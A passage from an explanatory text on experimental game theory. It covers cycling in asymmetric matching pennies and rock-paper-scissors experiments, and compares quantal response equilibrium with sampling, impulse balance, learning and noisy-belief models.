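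Under replicator dynamics, play averaged over a complete loop is exactly at the Nash equilibrium. The log-odds of Up, ln[p/(1 − p)], change at the rate (X + 1)q − 1. They end each loop where they began, so the average of (X + 1)q − 1 is zero and q averages 1/(X + 1). By the same argument, p averages one half. Replicator dynamics therefore predict cycles without an own-payoff effect, but experiments have found that effect many times.

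Smooth logit adjustment predicts the effect. In this theory, each group moves steadily from its current frequencies towards its logit response to the other group. It stops only at the QRE. To see how it gets there, let a and b be small deviations of p and q from their QRE values. When Left is too common by b, the row players' response is too high by about Ab, where A = λ(X + 1)p(1 − p). When Up is too common by a, the column players' response is too low by about Ba, where B = 2λq(1 − q). So:

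rate of change of a = −a + Ab

rate of change of b = −b − Ba

The terms Ab and −Ba turn the path clockwise, and the terms −a and −b pull it inward. In each unit of time, the path turns through √(AB) radians and its distance from the centre shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. At X = 9 and λ = 1, the path makes only a tenth of a turn per unit of time, so play would settle with no visible cycle. At λ = 10, it makes a full turn per unit of time, so several shrinking loops would be visible.

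Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, proved a stronger result for a related process. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method in which a learner keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff. In this version, the learner chooses by the logit rule. With small, frequent updates, the process becomes replicator dynamics plus a pull towards random choice. Any amount of noise rules out permanent loops, and every path in matching pennies leads to the QRE from any starting point. Kianercy and Galstyan believe that earlier researchers who reported permanent loops had mistaken slow convergence for them. The simulations in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) gave similar results. Learners who considered only immediate rewards followed closed cycles in a version of matching pennies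 when they never experimented with worse actions, and experimenting stabilised their play.

### Why large steps keep the spiral open

These results assume that people adjust a little at a time. In most experiments, everyone chooses at once and then everyone reacts at once. Suppose that in each round both groups move a fraction s of the way towards their logit responses. The deviations in the next round are then:

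new a = (1 − s)a + sAb

new b = (1 − s)b − sBa

With a measured in units of √A and b in units of √B, each round turns the path clockwise and multiplies its distance from the QRE by √[(1 − s)² + s²AB]. The distance shrinks only if s is less than 2/(1 + AB). For X = 9, this gives the following limits:

| λ | QRE (p, q) | AB | Largest step at which play settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89, 0.31 | 0.41 | Any |
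| 2 | 0.86, 0.19 | 1.5 | 81% of the way |
| 5 | 0.70, 0.12 | 10.8 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.61, 0.10 | 44.6 | 4% |

With larger steps, each group overshoots. By the time the row players have moved towards Up, the column players have moved towards Right, and the row players' new choice is out of date. Play moves away from the QRE but cannot leave the square of possible frequencies, so it never settles.

Cycling could easily happen in the laboratory. At a λ of 5.4, the best estimate for McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's X = 9 game, play settles only if the groups move less than about 15 per cent of the way in each round.

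Zhuang, Di and Wu (2013), in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, studied players who take turns moving all the way to their logit response, and proposed dropping any QRE that such players would not reach. In matching pennies with X = 9, that would exclude the QRE for every λ above about 1.7. But the test depends as much on how far players are assumed to move at each step as on the game, and the same equilibria are stable if people adjust gradually.

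Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, point out that the size of a group's step depends on both the share of people who reconsider in a round and how far those people move. A group takes small steps if each person moves only a little or if only a few people reconsider at a time.

Small groups can also keep cycling when the step is small enough that play would settle without chance variation. If four row players each choose Up half the time, the share of Up in a given round typically differs from one half by 25 percentage points. When Up is unusually common by chance, column players respond with more Right, and when Right is common, row players respond with more Down. Chance keeps pushing the group away from equilibrium, and the responses to each deviation move it clockwise, so the cycling can last for hundreds of rounds.

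### Selten and Chmura's twelve games

Experimenters need long records from many separate groups to detect a drift like this. The largest suitable data set came from Selten and Chmura, who ran their experiment to compare five theories of average play rather than to look for cycles.

They recruited 864 students at the University of Bonn, mostly in economics and law, for 54 sessions of 16 people. The subjects in each session played one game for 200 rounds, knew both players' payoffs, and kept the same role throughout. The experimenters split each session into two groups to get two independent observations from it, or 108 in all. Each group had four row players and four column players, who were matched at random within the group. The subjects did not know about the split.

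After every round, players saw their opponent's choice and payoff and their own total, but they could not take notes. Each point was worth 1.6 euro cents, and players earned about 24 euros on average in one and a half to two hours.

All twelve games had the clockwise structure of matching pennies. In pilot sessions with a game like Ochs's, many subjects reported that they had tried to cooperate, so Selten and Chmura made six of the games constant-sum, where players cannot gain jointly by cooperating. Twelve groups played each constant-sum game. In Game 1, for example, the payoffs were 10 and 8 for Up/Left, 0 and 18 for Up/Right, 9 and 9 for Down/Left, and 10 and 8 for Down/Right.

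Six groups played each of the other six games. These games were the same as the first six, except that the experimenters added a constant to the row player's payoffs in the Right column and to the column player's payoffs in the Up row. The constant doesn't change what either player gains by switching actions, so both games in a pair have the same Nash equilibrium and QRE.

### Counting the turns

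Xu and Wang (2010) found the first sign of rotation in these data, in *Social Spiral Pattern in Experimental 2x2 Games*. With four players in each role, a group is at one of 25 points, because the share of Up and the share of Left can each be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Xu and Wang added up the moves groups made from each point. The resulting arrows swirled around the centre in all twelve games, and in data from Goeree and colleagues.

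In *Observation of Evolutionary Velocity Field in Matching Pennies Game*, Xu and Wang (2011) ran symmetric matching pennies for 300 rounds with twelve groups, each with four players on each side. Average play was close to even, at p = 0.51 and q = 0.49, but the groups' play moved clockwise, and it moved faster when it was further from the centre.

Their measure of movement at a point averages the moves into and out of that point. Averaging avoids a false sign of inward movement, since an unusual round tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even when everyone plays at random. They found that groups moved almost exactly at right angles to the line from the centre, as they would on a closed loop. But this result does not favour closed loops over noisy spirals, because the averaging also tends to cancel any steady inward pull.

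Xu, Wang and Wang (2012), in *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2 × 2 games*, counted complete turns around the Nash equilibrium. They drew a line from the equilibrium straight down to the bottom edge of the square and joined each group's position in one round to its position in the next. They counted each clockwise crossing of the line, from right to left, as −1 and each crossing in the other direction as +1. A move that started or ended on the line counted as half a crossing. The sum over 200 rounds is the net number of turns. A group moving at random crosses equally often in both directions on average, so its expected total is zero.

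The table shows the average number of net clockwise turns per group, with the frequencies that Selten and Chmura reported.

| Games | Nash p, q | Constant-sum game: observed p, q | Turns | Its copy: observed p, q | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.08, 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.14, 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.18, 0.73 | 0.22, 0.53 | 4.0 | 0.25, 0.59 | 4.7 |
| 3 and 9 | 0.27, 0.91 | 0.20, 0.79 | 2.8 | 0.25, 0.83 | 2.3 |
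| 4 and 10 | 0.36, 0.82 | 0.29, 0.74 | 5.9 | 0.37, 0.70 | 6.3 |
| 5 and 11 | 0.36, 0.73 | 0.33, 0.66 | 8.2 | 0.33, 0.65 | 12.0 |
| 6 and 12 | 0.45, 0.64 | 0.45, 0.60 | 10.1 | 0.44, 0.60 | 9.0 |

The average movement was clockwise in all twelve games and significantly different from zero in every game except Game 9 (p = 0.09), which only six groups played. The movement was slow, with one turn taking about 17 rounds in Game 11 and 150 in Game 7. At these speeds, a group would have made at most three turns in the 52 or so rounds of Ochs's data that later analysts used.

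The cycles showed no clear sign of fading. Neither the number of turns (p = 0.70) nor the average distance from the equilibrium at which groups crossed the line (p = 0.31) differed significantly between the first and second hundred rounds. With only twelve games, these tests could miss a modest decline, but the results are hard to reconcile with play that settles within the first hundred rounds.

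The paper's table of equilibria appears to swap the two groups' frequencies, which is probably only a misprint. In Game 1, a line drawn from the wrong point would have registered a crossing only when all four row players chose Up, which would hardly ever happen when they chose it 8 per cent of the time.

Xu and colleagues used replicator dynamics to predict each game's cycle frequency from its payoffs, and games with faster predicted cycles tended to have faster observed ones. A version of the theory that divides payoffs by their average fitted slightly better than the standard version, but groups cycled at only about half the speed it predicted.

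This is weak support for replicator dynamics in particular. Xu and colleagues found that the distance between the Nash equilibrium and the centre of the square predicted the speeds about as well, but could not explain why. One likely reason is that the groups were small. In Game 1, row players chose Up so rarely that in about 70 per cent of rounds none of the four would have done so. This would have left the group on the edge of the square, where it had little room to circle under any theory of how its members play.

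### Rock-paper-scissors

Economists have looked for cycles more often in rock-paper-scissors, where a group that mostly plays rock should drift towards paper, then scissors, then rock again. In theory, if a win is much better than a draw and a loss is only slightly worse, the cycles should shrink and play should settle at the Nash equilibrium. If losses matter more than wins, the equilibrium is unstable and the cycles should persist.

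Early experiments found little evidence of cycles. Cason and colleagues report that their 2010 study of a four-action version, with twelve sessions of at least 80 rounds, found none. A study by Moshe Hoffman and colleagues, with 30 sessions of 100 rounds, also found none. The exception was *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* (Engle-Warnick and Hopkins, 2006), in which the same two people played each other throughout. It found strong cycles, although average play was close to equilibrium.

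Cason and colleagues suspected that the usual procedure hid the cycles. They had groups of eight play one stable and two unstable versions of the game, and each person earned the average payoff against the whole group. In the continuous treatments, subjects could change their mixture at any time during a three-minute period, and a coloured map on the screen showed what each mixture would currently earn. In the discrete treatments, they chose only once every nine seconds.

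Clear cycles appeared in continuous time. In the stable game with instant changes, groups crossed the researchers' counting line 24.1 times per period in the predicted direction and 5.8 times in the other. When the researchers reversed the order in which actions beat each other, the cycles reversed. Cycles were weaker in the discrete treatments, where the numbers of crossings in the two directions did not differ significantly in the stable game.

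Cycles were larger in the unstable games, as predicted, but they did not die out in the stable one. Groups there stayed about 0.1 away from the equilibrium in later periods. Cason and colleagues attribute this to large adjustment steps. In their simulations of the stable game, play settled when the step was below 0.3 and stayed further from equilibrium as the step grew beyond that. Across the four treatments, cycle size closely followed the likely step size. This is suggestive, though they worked out the prediction only after collecting the data.

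Later work suggests that most discrete-time experiments had been too short to detect cycles. In *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games* (Xu, Zhou and Wang, 2013), twelve groups of six played 300 rounds with random matching, and each player saw only their own opponent's choice. The groups made an average of 8.5 net turns in the predicted direction, though three of the twelve went slightly the other way. The rotation was not distinguishable from chance until about round 150. At this speed, a group would make only two or three turns in an experiment of 80 to 100 rounds.

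A simple noisy process reproduces this result. If every player in each round makes a logit response to the whole group's previous choices, a sensitivity of 0.2 per point gives the observed speed and also predicts how often groups visit each position. With so little sensitivity, an infinitely large group would settle almost at once, so in this model the random choices of six people keep the cycle going. Xu and colleagues note that the model assumes players knew the whole group's choices, which they never saw.

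### How individuals produce the cycle

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found a rule of play that depends only on what each player saw. In their experiment, 360 students in 60 groups of six played 300 rounds each. A draw was worth 1 and a win was worth 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. The researchers excluded one group whose members rarely changed their actions. The other groups cycled in the predicted direction at all five prizes, at 0.018 to 0.031 cycles per round. The size of the prize had no significant effect, and the cycling showed no sign of fading.

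Players who had just won tended to repeat their action. When the prize was at least 2, players who had just lost tended to switch to the action that would have beaten their opponent's last choice. If rock is common, paper players win and keep playing it, while scissors players lose and switch to paper, so paper becomes more common.

The researchers measured how often people stayed or switched after a win, a draw and a loss, and calculated the rotation that these rates alone would produce. With prizes of 2, for example, the calculated rotation was 0.026 turns per round and the observed rotation was 0.027. They then tried a model in which each player's choice depends only on that player's own last action. It predicted almost no rotation, and the little it predicted was in the wrong direction for four of the five prizes. Habits such as repeating or switching too often therefore cannot produce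 the cycles, which require players to react to what their opponents did.

Under the same rule in matching pennies, each player chooses whatever would have won the previous round. After Up/Left, the row player has won and stays with Up, while the column player has lost and switches to Right. If everyone did this every time, a group that started at one corner would make a quarter turn per round, or 50 turns in 200 rounds. The fastest of Selten and Chmura's games averaged 12 turns, so people there followed any such rule only loosely.

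Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenmanifold in Game*, looked for cycles in games with many more actions by reanalysing two experiments in which subjects set prices on a continuous scale. They divided the scale into 10 to 100 intervals and used replicator dynamics near the Nash equilibrium to predict the net movement between each pair of intervals. In one setting, sellers mostly cut prices in small steps and occasionally raised them sharply. In another, prices rose gradually and then dropped, and the theory predicted this reversal of the pattern. The predictions were statistically significant in every setting, but the p-values are far too small because the test treats thousands of overlapping measurements from the same group of people as independent.

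### What cycles contradict

Under random matching, Nash equilibrium is consistent with both a group whose players all randomise afresh each round and one whose players each stick to one action, with the action differing across players. The first group moves from any mix of actions to any other as often as it moves back, and the second does not move, so neither shows a net rotation.

QRE rules out rotation for the same reason, since its players choose with the same probabilities in every round. Lowering λ spreads the group's positions more widely but doesn't make them move in a consistent direction. Adding risk aversion or a bonus for focal actions only moves the centre. The cycles are therefore evidence against every static model fitted to these games so far, including those that match the averages almost perfectly.

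Cycles do fit a model in which people respond noisily to recent experience. The resting point of logit adjustment is the QRE, so a group can circle around the frequencies that the static model predicts. QRE can then describe average play over 200 rounds well even if it is wrong about how players choose from one round to the next. In Selten and Chmura's games, the movement is slow and irregular enough that averaging over it loses little. Cycling may matter more in short experiments, where a group's average depends on how much of a cycle it completes.

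The evidence so far is not enough to explain why the cycles last, because overshooting and chance variation in small groups both predict persistent rotation. Larger groups would help separate the two explanations, since chance variation averages out as a group grows and overshooting does not. Selten and Chmura's experiment, with four players per role, is too small for this comparison.

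## Do other models explain the same data as well?

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) assumes that the noise is in people's choices. But players can also produce an own-payoff effect if they always take the action that looks better from a few remembered rounds, or if they shift towards whichever action would have paid more in the last round. Selten and Chmura ran their twelve games to compare QRE and Nash equilibrium with three models of this sort.

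### Judging by a few rounds

In action-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls seven past choices by people in the other role and takes the action that would have earned more against them. If the two actions tie, the player picks either with equal probability. Apart from ties, the only randomness is in which choices the player recalls. The equilibrium is a pair of probabilities, p for Up and q for Left, at which players who draw their samples from p and q choose Up and Left with those same probabilities.

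For X = 9 the calculation takes three steps.

1. A row player whose sample contains k Lefts would have earned 9k with Up and 7 − k with Down. One Left is enough to favour Up, by 9 to 6. The row player therefore chooses Down only after seeing seven Rights, and p = 1 − (1 − q)⁷.
2. A column player would have earned a point from Left for every Down in the sample and a point from Right for every Up. The column player therefore chooses Left after seeing at most three Ups, and q is the probability of at most three Ups in seven draws.
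3. If p were 0.5, q would be 0.5 too, and row players would see at least one Left 99 per cent of the time. They would choose Up far more often than assumed. Raising p lowers q, and the two equations agree at about p = 0.68 and q = 0.15.

Row players favour Up in this equilibrium even though nobody makes an error in responding to their sample. Left is rare, but a sample of seven contains at least one Left 68 per cent of the time, and a single Left is enough for a row player to choose Up.

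In the sampling model, multiplying all of a player's payoffs by four doesn't change predicted play, because 36k is greater than 4(7 − k) exactly when 9k is greater than 7 − k, where k is the number of Lefts in a row player's sample of seven. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found almost no effect of payoff size, which the sampling model predicts and QRE has trouble explaining. The sampling model's weakness is that its predictions change in jumps as payoffs change. Its row players choose Up after seeing at least one Left for every X above 6, so it predicts the same play whether the prize is 7 or 700.

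Players need less information in payoff-sampling equilibrium, which Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein proposed in 1998. They don't have to know the payoff table or watch the opponent. Each player recalls the payoffs from several rounds of each action, the same number for both, and takes the action with the larger total. Selten and Chmura found that six rounds of each fitted best. At X = 9, one win in six rounds of Up earns 9 points, more than six rounds of Down can earn. The equilibrium is about p = 0.64 and q = 0.16.

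### Balancing regrets

In impulse balance equilibrium, players respond to missed payoffs instead of optimising. Selten explained the theory it grew out of with an archer who aims further left after missing to the right. A player who sees that the other action would have paid more receives an "impulse" towards it, equal to the difference in payoff. In equilibrium, each player's average impulses in the two directions are equal.

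In asymmetric matching pennies, a row player misses 1 point after Up/Right and X points after Down/Left. A column player misses 1 point after Up/Left and 1 point after Down/Right. The two balance conditions are:

p(1 − q) × 1 = (1 − p)q × X

pq × 1 = (1 − p)(1 − q) × 1

The column player's condition gives q/(1 − q) = (1 − p)/p. Putting that into the row player's condition gives [p/(1 − p)]² = X, so

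p = √X/(1 + √X) and q = 1/(1 + √X).

The model predicts (0.75, 0.25) at X = 9 and (0.67, 0.33) at X = 4. It has no parameter to estimate. Its predictions match the column players in McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's experiment almost exactly, but they overstate how often row players choose Up.

The row player's condition can also be written p = qX/(qX + 1 − q). Since qX is Up's expected payoff and 1 − q is Down's, this is Luce's ratio rule, and the same holds for the column player. Impulse balance equilibrium is therefore a regular QRE in these games, with Luce's rule in place of the logit rule. Its psychology is quite different, but it predicts the same choice frequencies as the Luce QRE, so data on those frequencies cannot distinguish the two models.

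The table compares the three models with the earlier ones, using McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's data. The log-likelihoods cover all four of their games and are calculated from rounded frequencies, so each may be off by a few units.

| Model | p, q at X = 9 | p, q at X = 4 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.64, 0.24 | 0.55, 0.33 | |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.20 | −6,451 |
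| QRE, a separate λ for each game | 0.69, 0.12 | 0.59, 0.21 | −6,187 |
| Impulse balance | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.67, 0.33 | −6,093 |
| Action sampling, seven choices | 0.68, 0.15 | 0.61, 0.27 | −6,084 |
| Payoff sampling, six rounds of each action | 0.64, 0.16 | 0.60, 0.26 | −6,035 |
| QRE with risk aversion | 0.65, 0.26 | 0.59, 0.35 | −5,927 |

All three alternative models fit these data better than risk-neutral QRE, even though QRE has four values of λ fitted to the data and the alternatives have nothing fitted to them. Adding risk aversion makes QRE fit much better than the alternatives again, but it requires a second parameter.

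Letting the sample size vary helps less than the fit at X = 9 suggests. With samples of four, action sampling predicts (0.68, 0.25) at X = 9, which is close to the data. But one Left in a sample of four is enough to favour Up for any X above 3, so the model predicts the same play at X = 4, where row players chose Up much less often.

### The ranking of 2008

Selten and Chmura judged each model by its squared distance from the data. For each group of eight players, they squared the differences between observed and predicted p and between observed and predicted q, then added the two squares. They averaged this sum over the groups that played each game, and then over the twelve games. Part of the distance is unavoidable because groups playing the same game differ, and no single prediction can match them all. That part averaged 0.0059, and the rest measures how far a model's predictions are from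 the average play in each game.

They fitted one parameter value to all twelve games. The average distances were 0.0096 for impulse balance, 0.0101 for payoff sampling, 0.0118 for action sampling, 0.0276 for QRE and 0.0320 for Nash equilibrium. In tests across the 108 groups, each of the three newer models beat QRE and Nash equilibrium at the 1 per cent level or better. QRE hardly differed from Nash equilibrium because its estimated λ of 8.84 per point leaves very little noise.

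The sample size of seven also seemed well supported. Selten had chosen it because of George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of short-term memory, and it then fit the data better than any other size from two to ten.

### The correction

Much of this did not hold up. *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'* (Brunner, Camerer and Goeree, 2009) reanalysed the data and corrected several errors. Nash equilibrium still fitted clearly worse than the other four models, which did about equally well. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree published this finding in 2011 as a comment, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*. Selten and Chmura accepted the corrections and said they deeply regretted the mistakes.

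Game 1 shows the size of the error. Column players chose Left 69 per cent of the time, while QRE predicts 88 per cent with λ = 8.84 and 63 per cent with λ = 1. The first column of distances below comes from the 2008 figures. The others use the corrected frequencies and predictions from *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2012), with λ = 1 for QRE. All the distances leave out the unavoidable part.

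| Model | 2008 figures | Corrected, all games | Six constant-sum games | Other six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse balance | 0.0037 | 0.0036 | 0.0037 | 0.0035 |
| Action sampling | 0.0059 | 0.0036 | 0.0013 | 0.0059 |
| QRE | 0.0217 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 | 0.0075 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.0260 | 0.0258 | 0.0225 | 0.0292 |

A better λ cuts QRE's distance from the data by more than three quarters. Its predictions now typically miss by about 7 percentage points, compared with 6 for the two rival models and 16 for Nash equilibrium. Action sampling also improves because its best sample size is twelve, not seven, but this removes the link to short-term memory. The frequency of Up in Game 3 has also been corrected to 0.163, from 0.198 in the 2008 paper.

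In a 2011 reply with Sebastian Goerg, Selten and Chmura called the claim of no difference exaggerated. They reran the comparisons with a test that makes weaker assumptions. Payoff sampling beat QRE over all games at the 5 per cent level and in the constant-sum games at the 0.1 per cent level. Action sampling beat QRE over all games, but only at the 10 per cent level. Impulse balance beat QRE in the games that were not constant-sum and tied with it overall, and no comparison favoured QRE.

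Both sides describe the same results. The sampling models fit better, but their advantage is small compared with the gap between all four models and Nash equilibrium, and it comes from one experiment. The reply makes a better point about parameters. Across the comment's four sets of estimates, which covered three experiments, the best λ ranged from 0 to 3.62, the best size for action samples from 1 to 12 and the best size for payoff samples from 1 to 6. Selten and his co-authors concluded that a model without parameters is more valuable because it makes its predictions before there are any data, while Brunner and his co-authors considered such a model less suitable for empirical work.

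### How much of the success is loss aversion?

Impulse balance has no free parameter partly because Selten fixed the weight on losses at two. A loss means getting less than the most a player could have guaranteed with a single action. To apply this weight, the modeller halves the part of each payoff above the guaranteed amount and computes the impulses from the result.

In asymmetric matching pennies the guaranteed amount is zero, so nothing counts as a loss and counting losses double has no effect. It has a large effect in Game 4 of Goeree and colleagues, where each player has a safe and a risky action. The safe action guarantees 160 cents, so a payoff of 10 cents counts as a loss of 150. With losses counted double, impulse balance predicts p = 0.50 and q = 0.64. Without the doubling, it predicts the same p but q = 0.47. The observed frequencies were 0.47 and 0.65, so the model succeeds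 in this game only with loss aversion.

Brunner and colleagues found that when they applied the same loss aversion to QRE and the two sampling models, all three did better than impulse balance. For example, QRE with a suitable λ gives about p = 0.48 and q = 0.66 for the transformed payoffs of Game 4. Loss aversion has the same effect here as the risk aversion that Goeree and colleagues added, because both make the safe actions more attractive.

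The result doesn't carry over to the twelve games. When Selten, Chmura and Goerg added loss aversion to the other models, Nash equilibrium and both sampling models fitted significantly worse. QRE fitted better in the games that were not constant-sum and worse in the constant-sum ones, but the overall difference was not significant. They suggested that something else must also explain why impulse balance fits those games, perhaps that its players never optimise.

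### Learning from round to round

The models discussed so far predict only average frequencies. A learning model also predicts a player's next choice from that player's past experience, so it can account for repeated choices, drifts and cycles that no fixed pair (p, q) allows.

Reinforcement learning is the simplest alternative. Ido Erev and Alvin Roth applied it in 1998 to experimental games with a unique mixed equilibrium and concluded that in some of them the equilibrium prediction "does very badly". In the version that Chmura and colleagues tested, a player keeps a running total of the points earned from each action and chooses each action in proportion to its total. In asymmetric matching pennies with X = 9, a row player who has won once with each action has totals of 9 and 1 and chooses Up 90 per cent of the time. With X = 1, the same history leads to an even split. An own-payoff effect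 therefore appears within a few rounds and fades only as column players learn to avoid Left.

Chmura and colleagues compared this rule with three others on the twelve games:

- *Action-sampling learning.* The player draws a fixed number of the opponents' past choices at random and takes the best reply to them.
- *Impulse-matching learning.* After every round, the player adds the difference between the two payoffs to the total of whichever action would have paid more, whether or not they chose it. They then choose each action in proportion to its total. The payoffs include the doubled losses.
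- *Self-tuning EWA* (experience-weighted attraction). The player gives each action a score that combines the payoffs it earned with, at half weight, the better payoffs it would have earned. Old experience counts for less when opponents' behaviour changes. The logit rule then turns the scores into probabilities.

The first test was whether simulated players could reproduce the averages. For each rule and game, the researchers ran 500 simulated groups of eight for 200 rounds, without using real players' choices. Impulse matching came closest, with a squared distance of about 0.0045, and action sampling was nearly as good at 0.0047. Both were very near the equilibrium models they are based on. Self-tuning EWA had a distance of 0.081, and reinforcement learning did about as badly.

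EWA and reinforcement learning failed in different ways. Simulated EWA players chose each action about half the time in every game. Reinforcement learners went wrong in particular games, such as Game 1, where they chose Left 35 per cent of the time, half the real frequency. At the start, when Up is still common, Right earns column players 18 points about half the time, and those early points probably affect the totals for the rest of the session. Reinforcement learning does converge to Nash equilibrium in constant-sum games, but it needs far more than 200 rounds.

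The second test used each rule to predict each real subject's next choice from that subject's own history. A prediction scores 1 if it gives probability one to the choice actually made, −1 if it gives that choice probability zero, and 0.5 if it gives both actions equal probability. The ranking changed completely. Self-tuning EWA came first, with an average score of 0.637, and impulse matching came second. Action sampling, which had predicted the averages well, did worse than assuming that everyone chose at the observed average frequencies.

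That last benchmark is the most important for QRE because it is the best that any model with fixed probabilities for each role could do. Calculated from the averages for each game, its score is about 0.60. Only EWA and impulse matching beat it significantly. Even perfect equilibrium predictions would therefore miss some systematic pattern in the data, but the best learning rule captures only a little of it, raising the score from about 0.60 to 0.637.

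Part of what it recovers is the subjects' habit of repeating their previous choice, which they did 74 per cent of the time, and more often as the session went on. A rule that always predicts a repeat still scores worse than tossing a coin, because it is completely wrong the other 26 per cent of the time. None of the four rules explicitly includes a tendency to repeat, and the researchers suggest adding one might improve the predictions.

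The two tests give different results, which makes it hard to name a best learning model. EWA predicts choices well from a real history, but it cannot generate a realistic one. Its estimated λ also differs, at 0.28 for the simulations and 0.44 for individual choices. Impulse matching is the only rule that did well in both tests.

### Many games, each played once

Comparing models on a dozen similar games may favor a model that suits those games. The alternative is to test models on many unrelated games, and on choices not used to set their parameters. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, did this with ten published data sets of two-player games in which people chose once, without learning from earlier rounds. They repeatedly split the data at random, fitted each model to one part and scored its predictions for the rest. They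 left out the sampling and impulse models, which they class as models of learning.

Nash equilibrium predicted worse than the behavioural models. The best predictor was quantal level-k, a model from Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson (1994), rather than QRE. It keeps the logit rule but drops the assumption that players know how their opponents behave. In this model, some players choose at random, and level-1 players give a logit response to random opponents. Level-2 players give a logit response to what they think level-1 players do, and may misjudge how accurate those players are.

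A level-k model closely fits the results of Goeree and Holt's one-shot game with a prize of $3.20. A level-1 column player expects a random opponent, so she has no reason to prefer Left or Right and chooses each half the time. A level-2 row player therefore expects Left half the time and almost always chooses Top, which offers the large prize. A level-2 column player expects level-1 row players to choose Top as well, so she chooses Right. With λ = 1 for level 1 and λ = 2 for level 2, counting 40 cents as one unit, a group of 93 per cent level-2 players and 7 per cent random ones would choose Top 96 per cent of the time and Left 17 per cent. The observed figures were 96 and 16. In QRE, by contrast, row players know how rare Left is.

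But the same parameter values fit the 44-cent version of the game poorly. They predict Top 30 per cent of the time and Left 60 per cent, while people chose them 8 and 80 per cent of the time. As with QRE, it is hard to fit both games with one set of parameter values, even though this model has five parameters.

Wright and Leyton-Brown worried about those parameters too. The best-fitting values did not match the meanings the model gives them, and a model of the same family with fewer parameters predicted better. They also tested the standard recommendation for the cognitive hierarchy model, that people reason 1.5 steps ahead on average, and estimated between 0.51 and 0.59 steps instead. They concluded that a good model needs to include two separate phenomena: people make costlier errors less often, which is the central idea of QRE, and their reasoning about other people is limited.

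A much larger study by Jian-Qiao Zhu and co-authors (2025) collected more than 90,000 choices in over 2,400 computer-generated matrix games, each played without feedback. A neural network trained on these choices predicted people's play better than the leading behavioural theories did. The researchers then rebuilt the network as an interpretable model and found that both the accuracy of people's responses and their ability to reason about opponents depended on the game's complexity. This is a problem for any version of QRE that uses a single λ for all games, and it offers one reason why estimates of λ have varied so much between experiments.

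## Is the noise in choices or in beliefs?

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) puts all the noise in choices and assumes that beliefs are accurate. But a row player who always picks the action that looks better will sometimes choose Down if their guess about what the column player will do changes from round to round. Both explanations can produce the same frequencies of Up and Left, so some researchers have asked subjects what they expect their opponents to do.

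### Exact replies to noisy beliefs

In the noisy belief equilibrium that Friedman proposed, each player draws a belief about the opponent at random and then chooses the best response to it without error. Action-sampling equilibrium, in which players reply to a handful of remembered choices, is nearly a special case. Friedman leaves the source of the error open and restricts beliefs with four axioms. Two are technical: any belief strictly between 0 and 1 is possible, and the probabilities change smoothly as the opponent's behaviour changes. The other two concern behaviour:

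- Belief-responsiveness: when an opponent plays an action more often, beliefs about that action shift upwards.
- Unbiasedness: a belief is as likely to be above the opponent's true frequency as below it.

In equilibrium, the players' replies to their beliefs generate the same frequencies that the beliefs are centred on.

For estimation, Friedman adds normally distributed noise to the log-odds of the true frequency, with a standard deviation of τ. In asymmetric matching pennies, the row player chooses Up whenever the believed frequency of Left is above 1/(X + 1), and the column player chooses Left whenever the believed frequency of Up is below one half. So

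p = Φ([ln(q/(1 − q)) + ln X]/τ) and q = Φ(−ln(p/(1 − p))/τ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With X = 9 and τ = 1.47, the solution is about p = 0.75 and q = 0.23. Half of the row players' beliefs about Left then lie between 10 and 45 per cent. A quarter lie below 10 per cent, and only those lead to Down. A larger prize lowers this threshold, so more beliefs exceed it and row players choose Up more often. The model therefore produces an own-payoff effect even though every player chooses the best response to their beliefs.

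Friedman proves that, in any single matching pennies game, noisy belief equilibrium and regular QRE permit exactly the same outcomes. Suppose the column player chooses Left with probability 1/(X + 1). Up and Down then pay the same, so a QRE row player chooses each half the time. A row player with noisy beliefs does so too, because half of those beliefs fall on each side of the threshold. As Left becomes more common, both theories predict more Up. The permitted outcomes fill the same rectangle. (At X = 4, noisy belief equilibrium permits less than 10 per cent of the possibilities if beliefs must be right on average as well as at the median.)

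Varying X doesn't help distinguish noisy choices from noisy beliefs either. Friedman and Ward (2019) show in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* that the equivalence extends to any set of games that differ only in X, such as Ochs's three.

### Where the predictions differ

Multiplying a player's payoffs by four doesn't change the belief at which two actions are worth the same, so it has no effect on noisy belief equilibrium. Friedman proves that no regular QRE can be unaffected both by multiplying payoffs and by adding a constant to them. A version that is unaffected by one and nearly unaffected by the other predicts almost random play.

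McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's three games with X = 9 test this directly. After allowing for correlation among each subject's fifty choices, Friedman finds no significant difference between any two of the games, with p-values from 0.38 to 0.95. Each game had only 24 to 36 subjects per role, so the tests could have missed a modest effect.

The fits also favour noisy beliefs. Across the four games in that experiment, the estimate of τ stays between 1.34 and 1.75, and the data are consistent with a single τ but firmly reject a single λ. With one τ for all four games, the log-likelihood is about −6,092 (calculated from rounded frequencies), which is better than the −6,187 for QRE, even though QRE has a separate λ for each game.

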